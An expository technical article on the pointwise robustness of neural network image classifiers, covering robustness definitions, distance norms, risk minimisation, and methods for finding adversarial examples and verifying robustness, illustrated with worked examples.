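# Pointwise Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers, the Local Smoothness Assumption and Risk Minimisation

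## Classifiers, training and small changes to an input

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is pointwise robust at a given input if it assigns the same class to every input in a stated neighbourhood of that one. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where this fails. A network correctly classified a photograph of a German road sign as a speed limit of 80, with confidence 0.999964. A few seconds of automated search produced a slightly altered copy, which the network classified as a speed limit of 30, with confidence 0.99.

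In the talk *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, Kwiatkowska (2018) showed the same sign and soon afterwards, while showing a slide of recent news, asked, "How can this happen if we have 99.9% accuracy?" The sign comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), and the best network's accuracy on the leaderboard on its *Results* page is nearly that high, at 99.71%, compared with 98.84% for people.

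### From pixels to a class

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255, or three such numbers if the image is in colour. These numbers, written in a row, form a vector, x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size to which Huang and colleagues scaled the signs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Nearby points are images with nearly the same numbers.

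The classifier computes one score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, the bias. Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, has an example with an image of only four pixels, x = (56, 231, 24, 2), and three classes. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the bias is 3.2, so the dog score is

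1.5·56 + 1.3·231 + 2.1·24 + 0·2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

"Cat" has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and bias 1.1, and scores −96.8. "Ship" has weights 0, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.3 and bias −1.2, and scores 60.75. "Dog" has the highest score, 437.9, so the output is "dog". The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For a linear classifier it consists of flat pieces, which the slides for Georgia Tech's *CS 4803 / 7643* describe as "hyperplanes cutting up space". An input's distance from the boundary depends on both its margin and how fast the scores change as the input changes, so an input with a large margin can still be close to the boundary. Changing the input can also make a lower-ranked class overtake the top class even when the runner-up cannot. In the four-pixel example the runner-up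 is ship, but no legal image scores higher as a ship than as a dog, because every dog weight exceeds the matching ship weight and pixel values are never negative. Cat came last, but raising the fourth pixel from 2 to 255 and lowering the second from 231 to 211 makes it the highest-scoring class, with 419.2 against 411.9 for dog.

A neural network computes many such sums in sequence. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define its basic unit, the neuron, as σ(w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, b is a bias and σ is an activation function. Each layer of neurons takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and the last layer gives the class scores. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without such a function, the extra layers would add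 nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

With ReLU units, the boundary can bend. The Georgia Tech slides list a problem that no linear classifier can solve, in which the input is a pair of numbers, with class 1 where the two have the same sign and class 2 where their signs differ. Four ReLU units are enough to solve it. They compute max(x₁+x₂, 0), max(−x₁−x₂, 0), max(x₁−x₂, 0) and max(x₂−x₁, 0), and the next layer adds the first two and subtracts the others. The result is |x₁+x₂| − |x₁−x₂|, which is positive exactly when the signs agree. For example, (2, 1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, and (2, −1) gives 1 − 3 = −2.

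Image networks do the same on a much larger scale. Huang and colleagues' network for handwritten digits has 12 layers and 600,810 parameters (weights and biases), and VGG16, a network for general photographs that they also examined, has 138,357,544. Every ReLU unit can add a crease to the scores as functions of x. Anyone can work out the four-pixel classifier's boundary by hand from its weights, but finding where the boundary of a network this size runs near a particular photograph takes a search or a proof.

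Confidence figures usually come from a final step called softmax, which turns the scores s₁, …, s_k into positive numbers that add up to 1. The confidence in class i is exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j, which keeps the classes in the same order. If the traffic-sign network ended in a softmax, as the other image networks in the paper did, then the score for "80" was higher than the score for "30" by at least ln(0.999964/0.000036), or about 10.2, on the original photograph, and lower by at least about 4.6 on the altered one. The alteration would then have shifted the gap between the two scores by at least about 15.

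### Loss, risk and test error

An optimisation program adjusts the network's weights to fit a set of labelled examples, using a loss, L(y, f(x)), to measure how bad an output is. Here f is the network's classifier and y is the true label of x, as assigned by the human labelling f*. The simplest loss is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 if f(x) = y and 1 otherwise.

The paper to which Huang and colleagues refer for the notion of risk is Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991). It assumes that inputs and labels come from a fixed but unknown probability distribution P(x, y), and it defines the risk as the expected loss:

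R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) dP(x, y).

With the 0/1 loss this integral is the probability that f misclassifies an input drawn from the distribution, which is the usual meaning of risk for a classifier. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute R(f). What a training program can compute is the average loss over the m training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/m) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_m, f(x_m))].

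Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the weights that make this average as small as possible. The 0/1 loss changes only in jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust a weight. Programs therefore usually minimise a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the true class. They repeatedly move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The cross-entropy is about 0.000036 on the original photograph of the 80 sign and about 4.6 or more on the altered copy, over a hundred thousand times as much. However, the loss on the altered copy isn't included in the average unless someone adds that copy to the training set.

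Vapnik studied a different gap, between empirical risk and risk. He bounded it by a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the learning machine's capacity (roughly, how many points it could label in every possible way). When there are few examples relative to the capacity, even a perfect score on the training set "does not guarantee a small probability of error".

Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve results on unseen data. Weight decay favours small weights by adding a penalty to the empirical risk, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Dropout sets a random subset of the network's units to zero at each training step. Vapnik gives an early example of the benefit of regularisation, using digits from US postal data with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained only to minimise empirical risk got 5.1% of the test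 digits wrong. The same architecture got 4.1% wrong after training with a method that included a special form of weight decay. People got about 2.5% wrong.

These percentages are test errors, the share of mistakes on labelled examples not used in training. Test error is the standard estimate of risk because the true distribution is unknown (*DS603 Lecture 1*, 2025). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, used this approach for the traffic-sign benchmark. They took 51,840 images in 43 classes from about ten hours of German road video, held back 12,630 of them for testing, and ranked the entries by 0/1 loss. The winner, a committee of networks, classified 99.46% of the test images correctly. The top accuracy on the later leaderboard, 99.71%, corresponds to about 37 mistakes.

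The estimate is a little rougher than 12,630 independent images would give, because each physical sign appears in 30 frames. The test set therefore contains only about 420 different signs, and a single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the winner's errors. The estimate is still good evidence of low risk on photographs of the same kind. But as Mądry and Kolter note in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, the inputs a system receives in practice do not follow the distribution that produced its training data. An extreme case is the altered 80 sign, which a search program picked because the network got it wrong.

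### How large is a small change?

If x′ is the altered input, the change is the vector δ = x′ − x, and a norm gives its size as one number. Three norms are in common use:

- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, |δ₁| + … + |δ_n|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of δ₁² + … + δ_n².
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

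Suppose a change to the four-pixel image raises the first pixel by 3, lowers the second by 4 and leaves the rest alone, so that δ = (3, −4, 0, 0). Its L1 norm is 7, its L2 norm is 5 and its L-infinity norm is 4. Limiting the L-infinity norm to ε means that each pixel can change by at most ε (*Adversarial examples*, course slides, 2025).

The choice of norm matters a good deal in high dimensions. In an image of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 but an L1 norm of about 31. Changing one number by 1 gives a norm of 1 on all three measures. The first change is therefore smaller than the second in L-infinity but larger in L1.

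The change to the 80 sign seems to be of the same kind as the specks. Huang and colleagues report an L1 distance of 0.004 and an L2 distance of 0.06 between the two photographs. These cannot be plain norms, because a vector's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. Huang and colleagues probably averaged over the entries. Their digit experiments fit this guess, because the search there could move a pixel across its full range, and averaging such changes makes the L2 figure the square root of the L1 figure. The L2 figures for two altered digits (0.17 and 0.14) are the square roots of the L1 figures (0.03 and 0.02). The sign follows the same pattern, since the square root of 0.004 is about 0.06. If the guess is right, the search altered about 0.4% of the 3,072 numbers, or about a dozen, by most of their range. The plain norms would then be roughly 12 in L1, 3.5 in L2 and close to 1 in L-infinity,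 where the maximum is 1, so the change would hardly be small in L-infinity.

### Two claims about risk and smoothness

Huang and colleagues begin by saying that the correctness of a classifier is traditionally measured by risk. They are interested in the safety of an individual decision, for which they require invariance, meaning that f must give the same class throughout a region around the image in question. Risk weights each image by how likely it is to occur, whereas invariance must hold for every image in the region, including those that no camera will ever record. If this distinction holds up, the 99.71% on the leaderboard concerns risk and the failure on the 80 sign concerns invariance, so the two results do not contradict each other.

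The paper also claims that regularisation such as dropout makes a classifier smoother, meaning that images within a distance ε of a training point receive the same class as that point. Kwiatkowska's talk repeats the claim. Neither offers experimental evidence for it, and the paper immediately adds that even "highly trained and smooth networks" misclassify slightly altered images. Its networks for digits, small colour pictures and general photographs all contained dropout layers, and the search found such images for every one of them. This casts doubt on the claim but does not refute it, because dropout may widen the region of constant class around a training point and still leave it narrower than the changes the search tried. The claim also concerns only the surroundings of training points, and the photographs a network classifies in use are not training points.

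## The definition of pointwise robustness

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, put the kind of invariance that Huang and colleagues require into a form that a program can measure. They call a classifier f (x, ε)-robust if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The robustness radius at x, which they call the pointwise robustness, is then

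ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }.

The infimum (inf) of a set of numbers is the greatest number that none of them falls below. For every ε smaller than ρ(f, x), all inputs within ε of x get the same class as x, and for every larger ε, some input within ε of x gets a different class. At ε = ρ(f, x), there may or may not be such an input, because two classes tie at the nearest point of the decision boundary and f may assign either class to that point.

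This definition requires choosing a reference class, a region, a distance and a quantifier, here "for every". The reference class is f(x), the network's own output at x. The region is the ball of all inputs within ε of x. Bastani and colleagues measure distance in the L-infinity norm, but any norm works, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still uses the same definition with a general Lp norm. In their experiments, Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, a change they consider too small to affect how a person labels the picture.

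Because robustness must hold for every x′ in the ball, a search can refute it by finding one adversarial example, an x′ in the ball with a different class from x. A search that finds none proves robustness only if it covered the whole ball. *Proving Neural Network Robustness* is a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing such properties so that a program can check them. Its definition uses "forall" to cover infinitely many perturbations and also requires the altered image to be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

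### A worked example

Suppose that f maps an input (a, b) to the sign of 3a + 4b − 5. At (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the class is positive, and it can change only once the score has fallen by 8. The distance to the nearest point where this happens depends on the norm. Under L-infinity, a perturbation of size ε can lower both coordinates by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Under L1, the absolute changes to the two coordinates can total at most ε, so the largest reduction is 4ε, achieved by lowering only b, which has the larger weight. Under L2, the largest reduction is √(3² + 4²)ε = 5ε, achieved by moving at right angles to the boundary.

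| Norm | Largest fall in score per unit of distance | Radius at (3, 1) | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |
| L2 | 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| L-infinity | 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general rule. For distances in the Lp norm, divide the score by the Lq norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The rule follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, which limits how far a change of a given size can move a weighted sum. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary and the nearest one counts. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the radius of a linear classifier as

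ρ(f, x) = min over j ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q,

where c = f(x), and s_j and w_j are the score and the weights of class j.

For the four-pixel image that the linear classifier labels "dog", this formula gives an L-infinity distance of 377.15/4.75 ≈ 79.4 to ship and 534.7/7.1 ≈ 75.3 to cat. Cat is nearer, but both boundary points have negative pixel values. If pixels must stay between 0 and 255, only cat can score higher than dog, and the first and third pixels reach zero before it does, which raises the radius to about 109. The set of valid inputs is therefore part of the definition. The formula also fails for a deep network, because the weights that apply at x change from one linear piece of the network to the next.

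### Predicted class or true label

The definition of (x, ε)-robustness does not refer to the true label. If the true class of (3, 1) is negative, then f misclassifies it, but the radius is still 1.6. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every image is robust at every image for every ε, so its radius is infinite.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defines classification robustness with the true label y in place of f(x), so the network must assign class y to every x′ within ε of x. Since this includes x itself, the definition is equivalent to pointwise robustness plus a correct answer at x. The Vehicle tutorial uses this version. For training, however, the paper recommends comparing the output at x′ with the network's current output at x. Comparing with y instead would penalise a network for instability when it is stable around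 x but wrong there, and the engineer could no longer weight accuracy and robustness separately.

A third definition compares f(x′) with the true label of x′ itself, so x′ counts as adversarial only if f misclassifies it. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) call this the error-region definition in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* and compare it with the other two. The three definitions differ most clearly on a constant classifier and on a perfect one.

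| f(x′) must equal | Constant classifier | Perfect classifier (f = f*) |
|---|---|---|
| f(x), the predicted class of x | never fails | fails at x if the true class changes within ε |
| f*(x), the true label of x | fails at every x of another class | fails at x if the true class changes within ε |
| f*(x′), the true label of x′ | fails at x if another class occurs within ε | never fails |

The three definitions agree if f is correct at x and the true class is constant within ε of x. Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska et al. (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, give an example where the true class is not constant. The inputs are bit strings labelled by parity, meaning whether a chosen set of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in that set changes the true label, so when ε is one bit, a perfect classifier fails the first two definitions at every input. Gourdeau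 et al. therefore prefer the definition that compares f(x′) with f*(x′).

Diochnos and colleagues found cases where the predicted-class definition instead overstates robustness. They studied rules that output yes if every bit on a list is 1 and no otherwise, applied to random strings. For example, a learned rule might list 100 bits when the true rule lists only 10. In a typical string, about 50 of the 100 bits are 0, and the learned rule's output changes only after all 50 have flipped, so the predicted-class definition puts its robustness at about 50 flips. The other definition puts it at about five, because that many flips are enough to make the true answer yes while the learned rule still outputs no.

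The error-region definition is hard to use in practice because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, the perturbed inputs have no labels. Work on images therefore uses one of the first two definitions and assumes that the true class is constant within ε of each input.

### From minimal distortion to safety at a point

The definition began as an optimisation problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Given an image x and a target class l, the problem is to find the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, for which the classifier f puts x + r in class l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. D(x, l) denotes the resulting image, the closest one to x that f puts in class l. The L2 robustness radius at x is the distance from x to the nearest D(x, l) among all classes l other than f(x).

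*DeepFool* dropped the target class and defined a classifier's robustness at x as the size of the smallest L2 change that alters its output. Bastani and colleagues switched to the L-infinity norm, which they also attribute to Szegedy and colleagues, and added a threshold ε, below which adversarial examples should not exist. The threshold turns robustness at x from a distance into a yes-or-no property. This lets Bastani and colleagues count failures across inputs with the adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs where the smallest change that alters the output is at most ε.

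Huang and colleagues call their version safety at a point, and note that others call it pointwise robustness or local adversarial robustness. The user specifies the region by its size or as all images whose salient features are of the same type. The region can also lie in a hidden layer. Each layer k turns x into a list of numbers, called activations, and the user can draw a region η_k around that list. The network is safe for x and η_k if every list of activations in η_k leads to the same final class as x. If k is the input layer and the region is a ball, this is (x, ε)-robustness.

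They justify using hidden layers by the view that deeper layers gradually bring images into a form in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. But they have to assume that a human observer would regard all activations in η_k as close enough to those of x to deserve the same class. It is hard to see how anyone could judge this for two lists of hidden activations, as a person can for two photographs.

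A hidden region can also contain activations that no input produces. In the four-unit ReLU network that tests whether two numbers have the same sign, the input (2, 1) gives the hidden activations (3, 0, 1, 0). The region within 0.7 of these in every coordinate contains (2.3, 0, 1.7, 0.7), which the next layer turns into 2.3 + 0 − 1.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, the other class. By the definition, the network is therefore unsafe at (2, 1) for this region. But the third and fourth units receive opposite numbers, so at least one of them outputs zero for every input, and no input can produce (2.3, 0, 1.7, 0.7). Every input whose activations fall in the region gets the same class as (2, 1). Safety in a hidden layer implies safety for images if η_k includes the activations of every image in the input region, but a network can be safe for all those images and still be unsafe in the hidden layer.

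### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Only a constant classifier can be (x, ε)-robust at every x. If f puts two inputs in different classes, the straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε, and the class must change across at least one step. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different classes, so f is robust at neither. This argument works for any ε above zero, provided that the points along the line are valid inputs. Images meet this condition because a blend of two images is also an image (if pixel values are whole numbers, ε must be at least one grey level).

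Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if f is (x, ε)-robust at two points and gives them different classes, the points are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both classes. A classifier can therefore be robust at all the inputs that matter only if there are gaps between its classes where its output can change.

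Leino and colleagues allow for such gaps by giving the classifier an extra output, ⊥, to abstain. Their global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless at least one of them gets ⊥. In the two-dimensional example, with ε = 1 in L2, abstaining wherever the score is from −2.5 to 2.5 is enough. The score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so any two inputs that still get different classes must be more than 1 apart. The point (3, 1) has a score of 8 and keeps its class. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so global robustness means little without a measure of accuracy.

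Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use a confidence threshold κ instead. If the confidence at any input x exceeds κ, every x′ within ε of x must have the same class as x. This allows the class to change where confidence is low. In the example, if confidence comes from a softmax over the scores 3a + 4b − 5 and 0, the property holds for an L2 distance ε of 0.5 when κ is about 0.92, and for an ε of 1 when κ is about 0.993.

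A weakness of this definition is that confidence depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the two weights and the bias by ten doesn't change any class or radius, but it raises the κ required for a distance of 0.5 to within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1. The abstention rule avoids this problem if its cut-off grows in proportion to the weights, as in Leino and colleagues' construction. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) searches for the smallest confidence at which such a property holds for a given class. It also includes a targeted version that rules out only changes into one chosen class, for networks whose designers can tolerate other mistakes.

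*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreement on what global robustness means. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures the probability of a violation instead of requiring robustness everywhere.

### Variants of the local property

Other definitions keep the neighbourhood of a single x but change what must hold inside it. In the table, s(x) is the list of scores, conf(x) is the network's confidence in its top class at x, and y is the true label. The first three variants come from Casadio and colleagues. The next four appear in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025), which partly adapts them from earlier work.

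| Variant | Condition for every x′ within ε of x | Relation to (x, ε)-robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ | implies it if δ is below half the margin (L-infinity on the scores) |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ | implies standard robustness with δ = Lε |
| Strong classification robustness | confidence in y > η | implies it, and a correct class, if η ≥ 0.5 |
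| Relaxed robustness | f(x′) = f(x), or conf(x′) < τ | follows from it |
| Strong robustness | f(x′) = f(x) and conf(x′) > τ₂, unless conf(x) < τ₁ | implies it if conf(x) ≥ τ₁ |
| Smoothness | confidence in f(x) changes by less than τ | implies it if conf(x) − τ ≥ 50% |
| Top-k robustness | the same k classes have the highest scores | the same for k = 1; no implication either way for larger k |
| Probabilistic robustness | (no condition on every x′) a random x′ changes class with probability at most q | follows from it |

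Bounding the change in the scores and keeping the class constant are different requirements. Within an L2 distance of 1.5 from (3, 1) the class never changes, yet the score ranges from 0.5 to 15.5, so standard robustness fails for any δ below 7.5. If δ is too loose, standard robustness can hold even when the class changes. Casadio and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on pictures of clothing and on German traffic signs, with a penalty that favours Lipschitz robustness. The verification program Marabou confirmed standard robustness for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the signs, but classification robustness for only 34% and 4.5%. Some of the shortfall may come from misclassified images, since their definition of classification robustness uses the true label. Lipschitz robustness held for none of the images, for any network they trained. It is the strictest of these conditions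 close to x, where even a tiny change in the scores can be too large for the distance from x.

Afzal and colleagues motivate their confidence-based variants with pairs of small colour images that differ by at most 16/255 per pixel. A network labelled one picture "horse" with 85.64% confidence and an altered copy "deer" with 24.13%, so it is not robust at that picture in the standard sense. It does have relaxed robustness there with a threshold of 80%, because no altered copy gets a wrong class with that much confidence. In another pair, the class stayed "ship" while the confidence fell from 96.17% to 22.21%. That copy violates strong robustness if τ₂ is 30%, though not standard robustness.

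Confidence involves exponentials, which most verification programs can't handle, so Afzal and colleagues replace it with a condition on the scores. For a threshold of 80%, the top score must exceed every other by at least ln 4, or about 1.39. If no misclassified x′ in the neighbourhood meets this condition, then none has a confidence above 80%. But with ten classes, an input can meet the condition with a confidence as low as 31%, so a failed check does not prove that the network makes a confident mistake.

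Probabilistic robustness measures the chance that a random perturbation leaves the class unchanged, rather than requiring every perturbation to do so. The user chooses the probability distribution for the perturbations. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the framework to Webb and colleagues (2018). In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a classifier fails at x only if the chance of an error in the neighbourhood exceeds a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, this is the strict property, except that it still allows errors that have probability zero. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that keeping the risk of error below an acceptable level is enough for reliability and safety.

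Whether it is enough depends on where the perturbations come from. Suppose they are spread evenly over the disc of radius 2 around (3, 1). The boundary is 1.6 away and cuts off about 5% of the disc, so f is not (x, 2)-robust but passes with a tolerance of 10%. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary at the same distance would cut off less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the ball. Random noise would practically never land there, but a search program that follows the slope of the score would move directly towards it. Casadio and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Standard robustness held for 100% of their random samples from the neighbourhoods, but for their normally trained networks the verifier could confirm it at no more than 0.5% of the images.

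## How the robustness radius is computed and summarised

A short formula gives the robustness radius of a linear classifier. For a deep network, a program has to narrow down ρ(f, x) with upper and lower bounds. An adversarial example at distance d from x shows that ρ is at most d. Showing that ρ is at least ε requires a certificate, which is a proof that no input closer than ε is adversarial. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, call the distance to the nearest adversarial example the maximum safe radius, and point out that finding an adversarial example gives only a loose upper bound on it. For one image in the paper, an L2 change of 0.88 switches a network's answer from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", which shows that the radius is at most 0.88, though it could be much smaller, such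 as 0.1.

A search that finds nothing gives no bound on the robustness radius. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports an example from the annual competition for verification programs. Many of the 60 problems in one test have counterexamples (inputs that break the property in question) in places that gradient-based searches tend to miss. The simplest entrant, SuperSimple, searches by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the neighbourhood. It found no counterexamples in this test, while the strongest tool found 45.

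### A search with a price on distance

In practice Szegedy and colleagues could only approximate r, the smallest L2 change that takes x into a chosen class l. The requirement f(x + r) = l gives a program no slope to follow, because the class changes only in jumps. They therefore replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the network's confidence in l rises, and the constant c sets how much weight distance gets. The minimisation uses box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that follows the slope, estimates the curvature from its recent steps and keeps each variable within set limits. A line search tries different values of c.

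The linear classifier with score 3a + 4b − 5 shows what the line search does. At (3, 1) its L2 radius is 1.6. Suppose that confidence comes from a softmax over this score and 0, and ignore the pixel limits. With c = 4, distance is expensive, so the best r has length 1.32 and the class stays the same. With c = 1, the best r has length 1.88, which changes the class but overshoots the boundary. At c = 2.5 the length is exactly 1.6. The line search should therefore look for the largest c that still changes the class. (The paper says the minimum, which looks like a slip, since lowering c makes distance cheaper and the change larger.)

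The answer is exact here because the loss is convex, so L-BFGS finds its global minimum. A deep network's loss can have many local minima, and L-BFGS may stop at one that is further from x than necessary. The result is then an upper bound on ρ, possibly a loose one. Szegedy and colleagues still found adversarial examples this way for every network and every image they tried.

### The network as a list of constraints

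Bastani and colleagues start from an exact description of the network. They introduce a variable for the output of every unit and write down how the variables depend on one another. A weighted sum becomes a linear equation. A ReLU unit with input z and output a becomes a choice between two cases:

(z < 0 and a = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z).

A last group of constraints requires the score of class l to be at least as high as every other score. With the added condition that no pixel differs from its value in x by more than ε, the smallest ε for which all the constraints have a solution is the L-infinity distance from x to class l. The smallest of these distances over all classes other than f(x) is ρ(f, x).

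Everything in this description is linear except the choice between two cases for each ReLU unit. Fixing a case for every unit leaves a linear program, the problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle large ones quickly. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases, which is too many to solve one by one.

Bastani and colleagues solve only one of these linear programs. They fix every unit to the case that holds at x, which confines the search to the region around x where the network is linear. They also try only one target class, the runner-up at x. Either restriction can exclude the nearest adversarial example, but neither can create a false one, so the result, ρ̂, is never smaller than ρ.

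A network with one input and one ReLU unit can show the error. Suppose its score is x + 4 − 6·max(x − 1, 0), and the sign of the score determines the class. At x = 0 the unit is off, and while it stays off the score is x + 4. This reaches zero at x = −4, so the linear program returns a radius of 4. With the unit on, the score is 10 − 5x, which reaches zero at x = 2, so the true radius is 2. Considering only the runner-up class can also make the computed radius too large, as in the four-pixel example, where ship was the runner-up but cat was nearer.

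The argument for searching only the linear region is that, according to one widely held explanation, the linear behaviour of networks causes adversarial examples. The method is also fast because it first solves the program with the equations alone, then adds only the inequalities that the solution violates, and repeats. This takes about 1.5 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, about the same as the L-BFGS search. Solving the full program at once took more than two minutes.

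### Adversarial frequency and severity

A radius describes one input. To describe a network, Bastani and colleagues pair the adversarial frequency, the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε, with the adversarial severity, the average radius among those inputs:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε].

A low severity μ is bad because it means the adversarial examples are close. Suppose five images have radii of 3, 8, 19, 40 and 60 grey levels and ε is 20. The frequency is 60% and the severity is (3 + 8 + 19)/3 = 10. If further training raises the radius of 19 to 25, the frequency improves to 40%, but the severity worsens to 5.5 because only the two closest failures remain. Bastani and colleagues treat frequency as the more important number and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

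They tested LeNet, an early image network, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 20. They also fine-tuned the network. They computed an adversarial example for each training image, added these examples to the training set, trained further at a lower learning rate, and then repeated these steps.

| LeNet | Accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by linear program |
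|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 11.7 |

The first row contains two very different estimates for the same network. A third search, the signed gradient method, would have made the network look even more robust. It moves every pixel by 20 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and it found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images, a frequency of 0.01%. Each search can only overestimate a radius, so each frequency is a lower bound for those images. The highest is therefore the closest to the true frequency, but we can't tell from these searches how large the gap is.

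Fine-tuning on the L-BFGS examples cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but hardly at all when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the examples found by one search method. The same objection applies less strongly to their own fine-tuned network, which does best when measured with the search that supplied its training examples. When measured with L-BFGS, it does slightly worse than the network fine-tuned on L-BFGS examples, though still better than the original.

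The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, were much worse. A 23-layer network called network-in-network had 91.31% accuracy but an adversarial frequency of 61.5%, meaning that at least that share of the test images had an adversarial example within 20 grey levels. The severity was only 2.82 grey levels. Fine-tuning lowered the frequency to 59.6% and raised the severity to 3.88, but accuracy fell to 90.35%.

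### Exhaustive search, layer by layer

The linear program can't certify anything, because it never looks outside one linear region. Huang and colleagues wanted a search whose failure would count as a proof. Their program, DLV, works as follows:

1. It takes a region around x, or around the activations of x in a hidden layer.
2. It takes a set of steps, each of which raises or lowers some of the coordinates by a fixed amount.
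3. Starting from x, it applies the steps in every possible order until they lead out of the region, and checks the class at each point on the way. Huang and colleagues call each such path a ladder.
4. If the class never changes, it moves to the next layer. There it picks a region that covers the previous one, and steps fine enough to build the previous layer's steps out of them.

Some hidden activations do not correspond to any input. For each class change it finds in a hidden layer, DLV therefore uses Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, to search for a matching input.

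Huang and colleagues demonstrate DLV on a network that decides whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and an accuracy above 99%. The input is (3.59, 1.11), and the region extends 1 on either side of it in each coordinate. With steps of size 1, DLV checks nine points, the centre and its eight neighbours, and all nine get the same class. The region also contains points of the other class, but they lie between these nine. DLV then moves to the first hidden layer, selects two of the 20 units and explores a range of about 3.6 on either side of their values. These steps form a different, finer pattern when mapped back to the plane, and one of the points falls in the other class, so the network is not safe at (3.59, 1.11).

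The steps of size 1 were not minimal. A step is minimal if no finer step can stop partway at a point whose class differs from the classes at both ends. If the two ends of a minimal step share a class, every point between them does too, so checking the ends is enough. Huang and colleagues prove that if the steps are minimal and together cover the region, a search that finds no class change establishes safety. Without minimality, a safe region will still pass with any set of steps, but passing does not establish that a region is safe.

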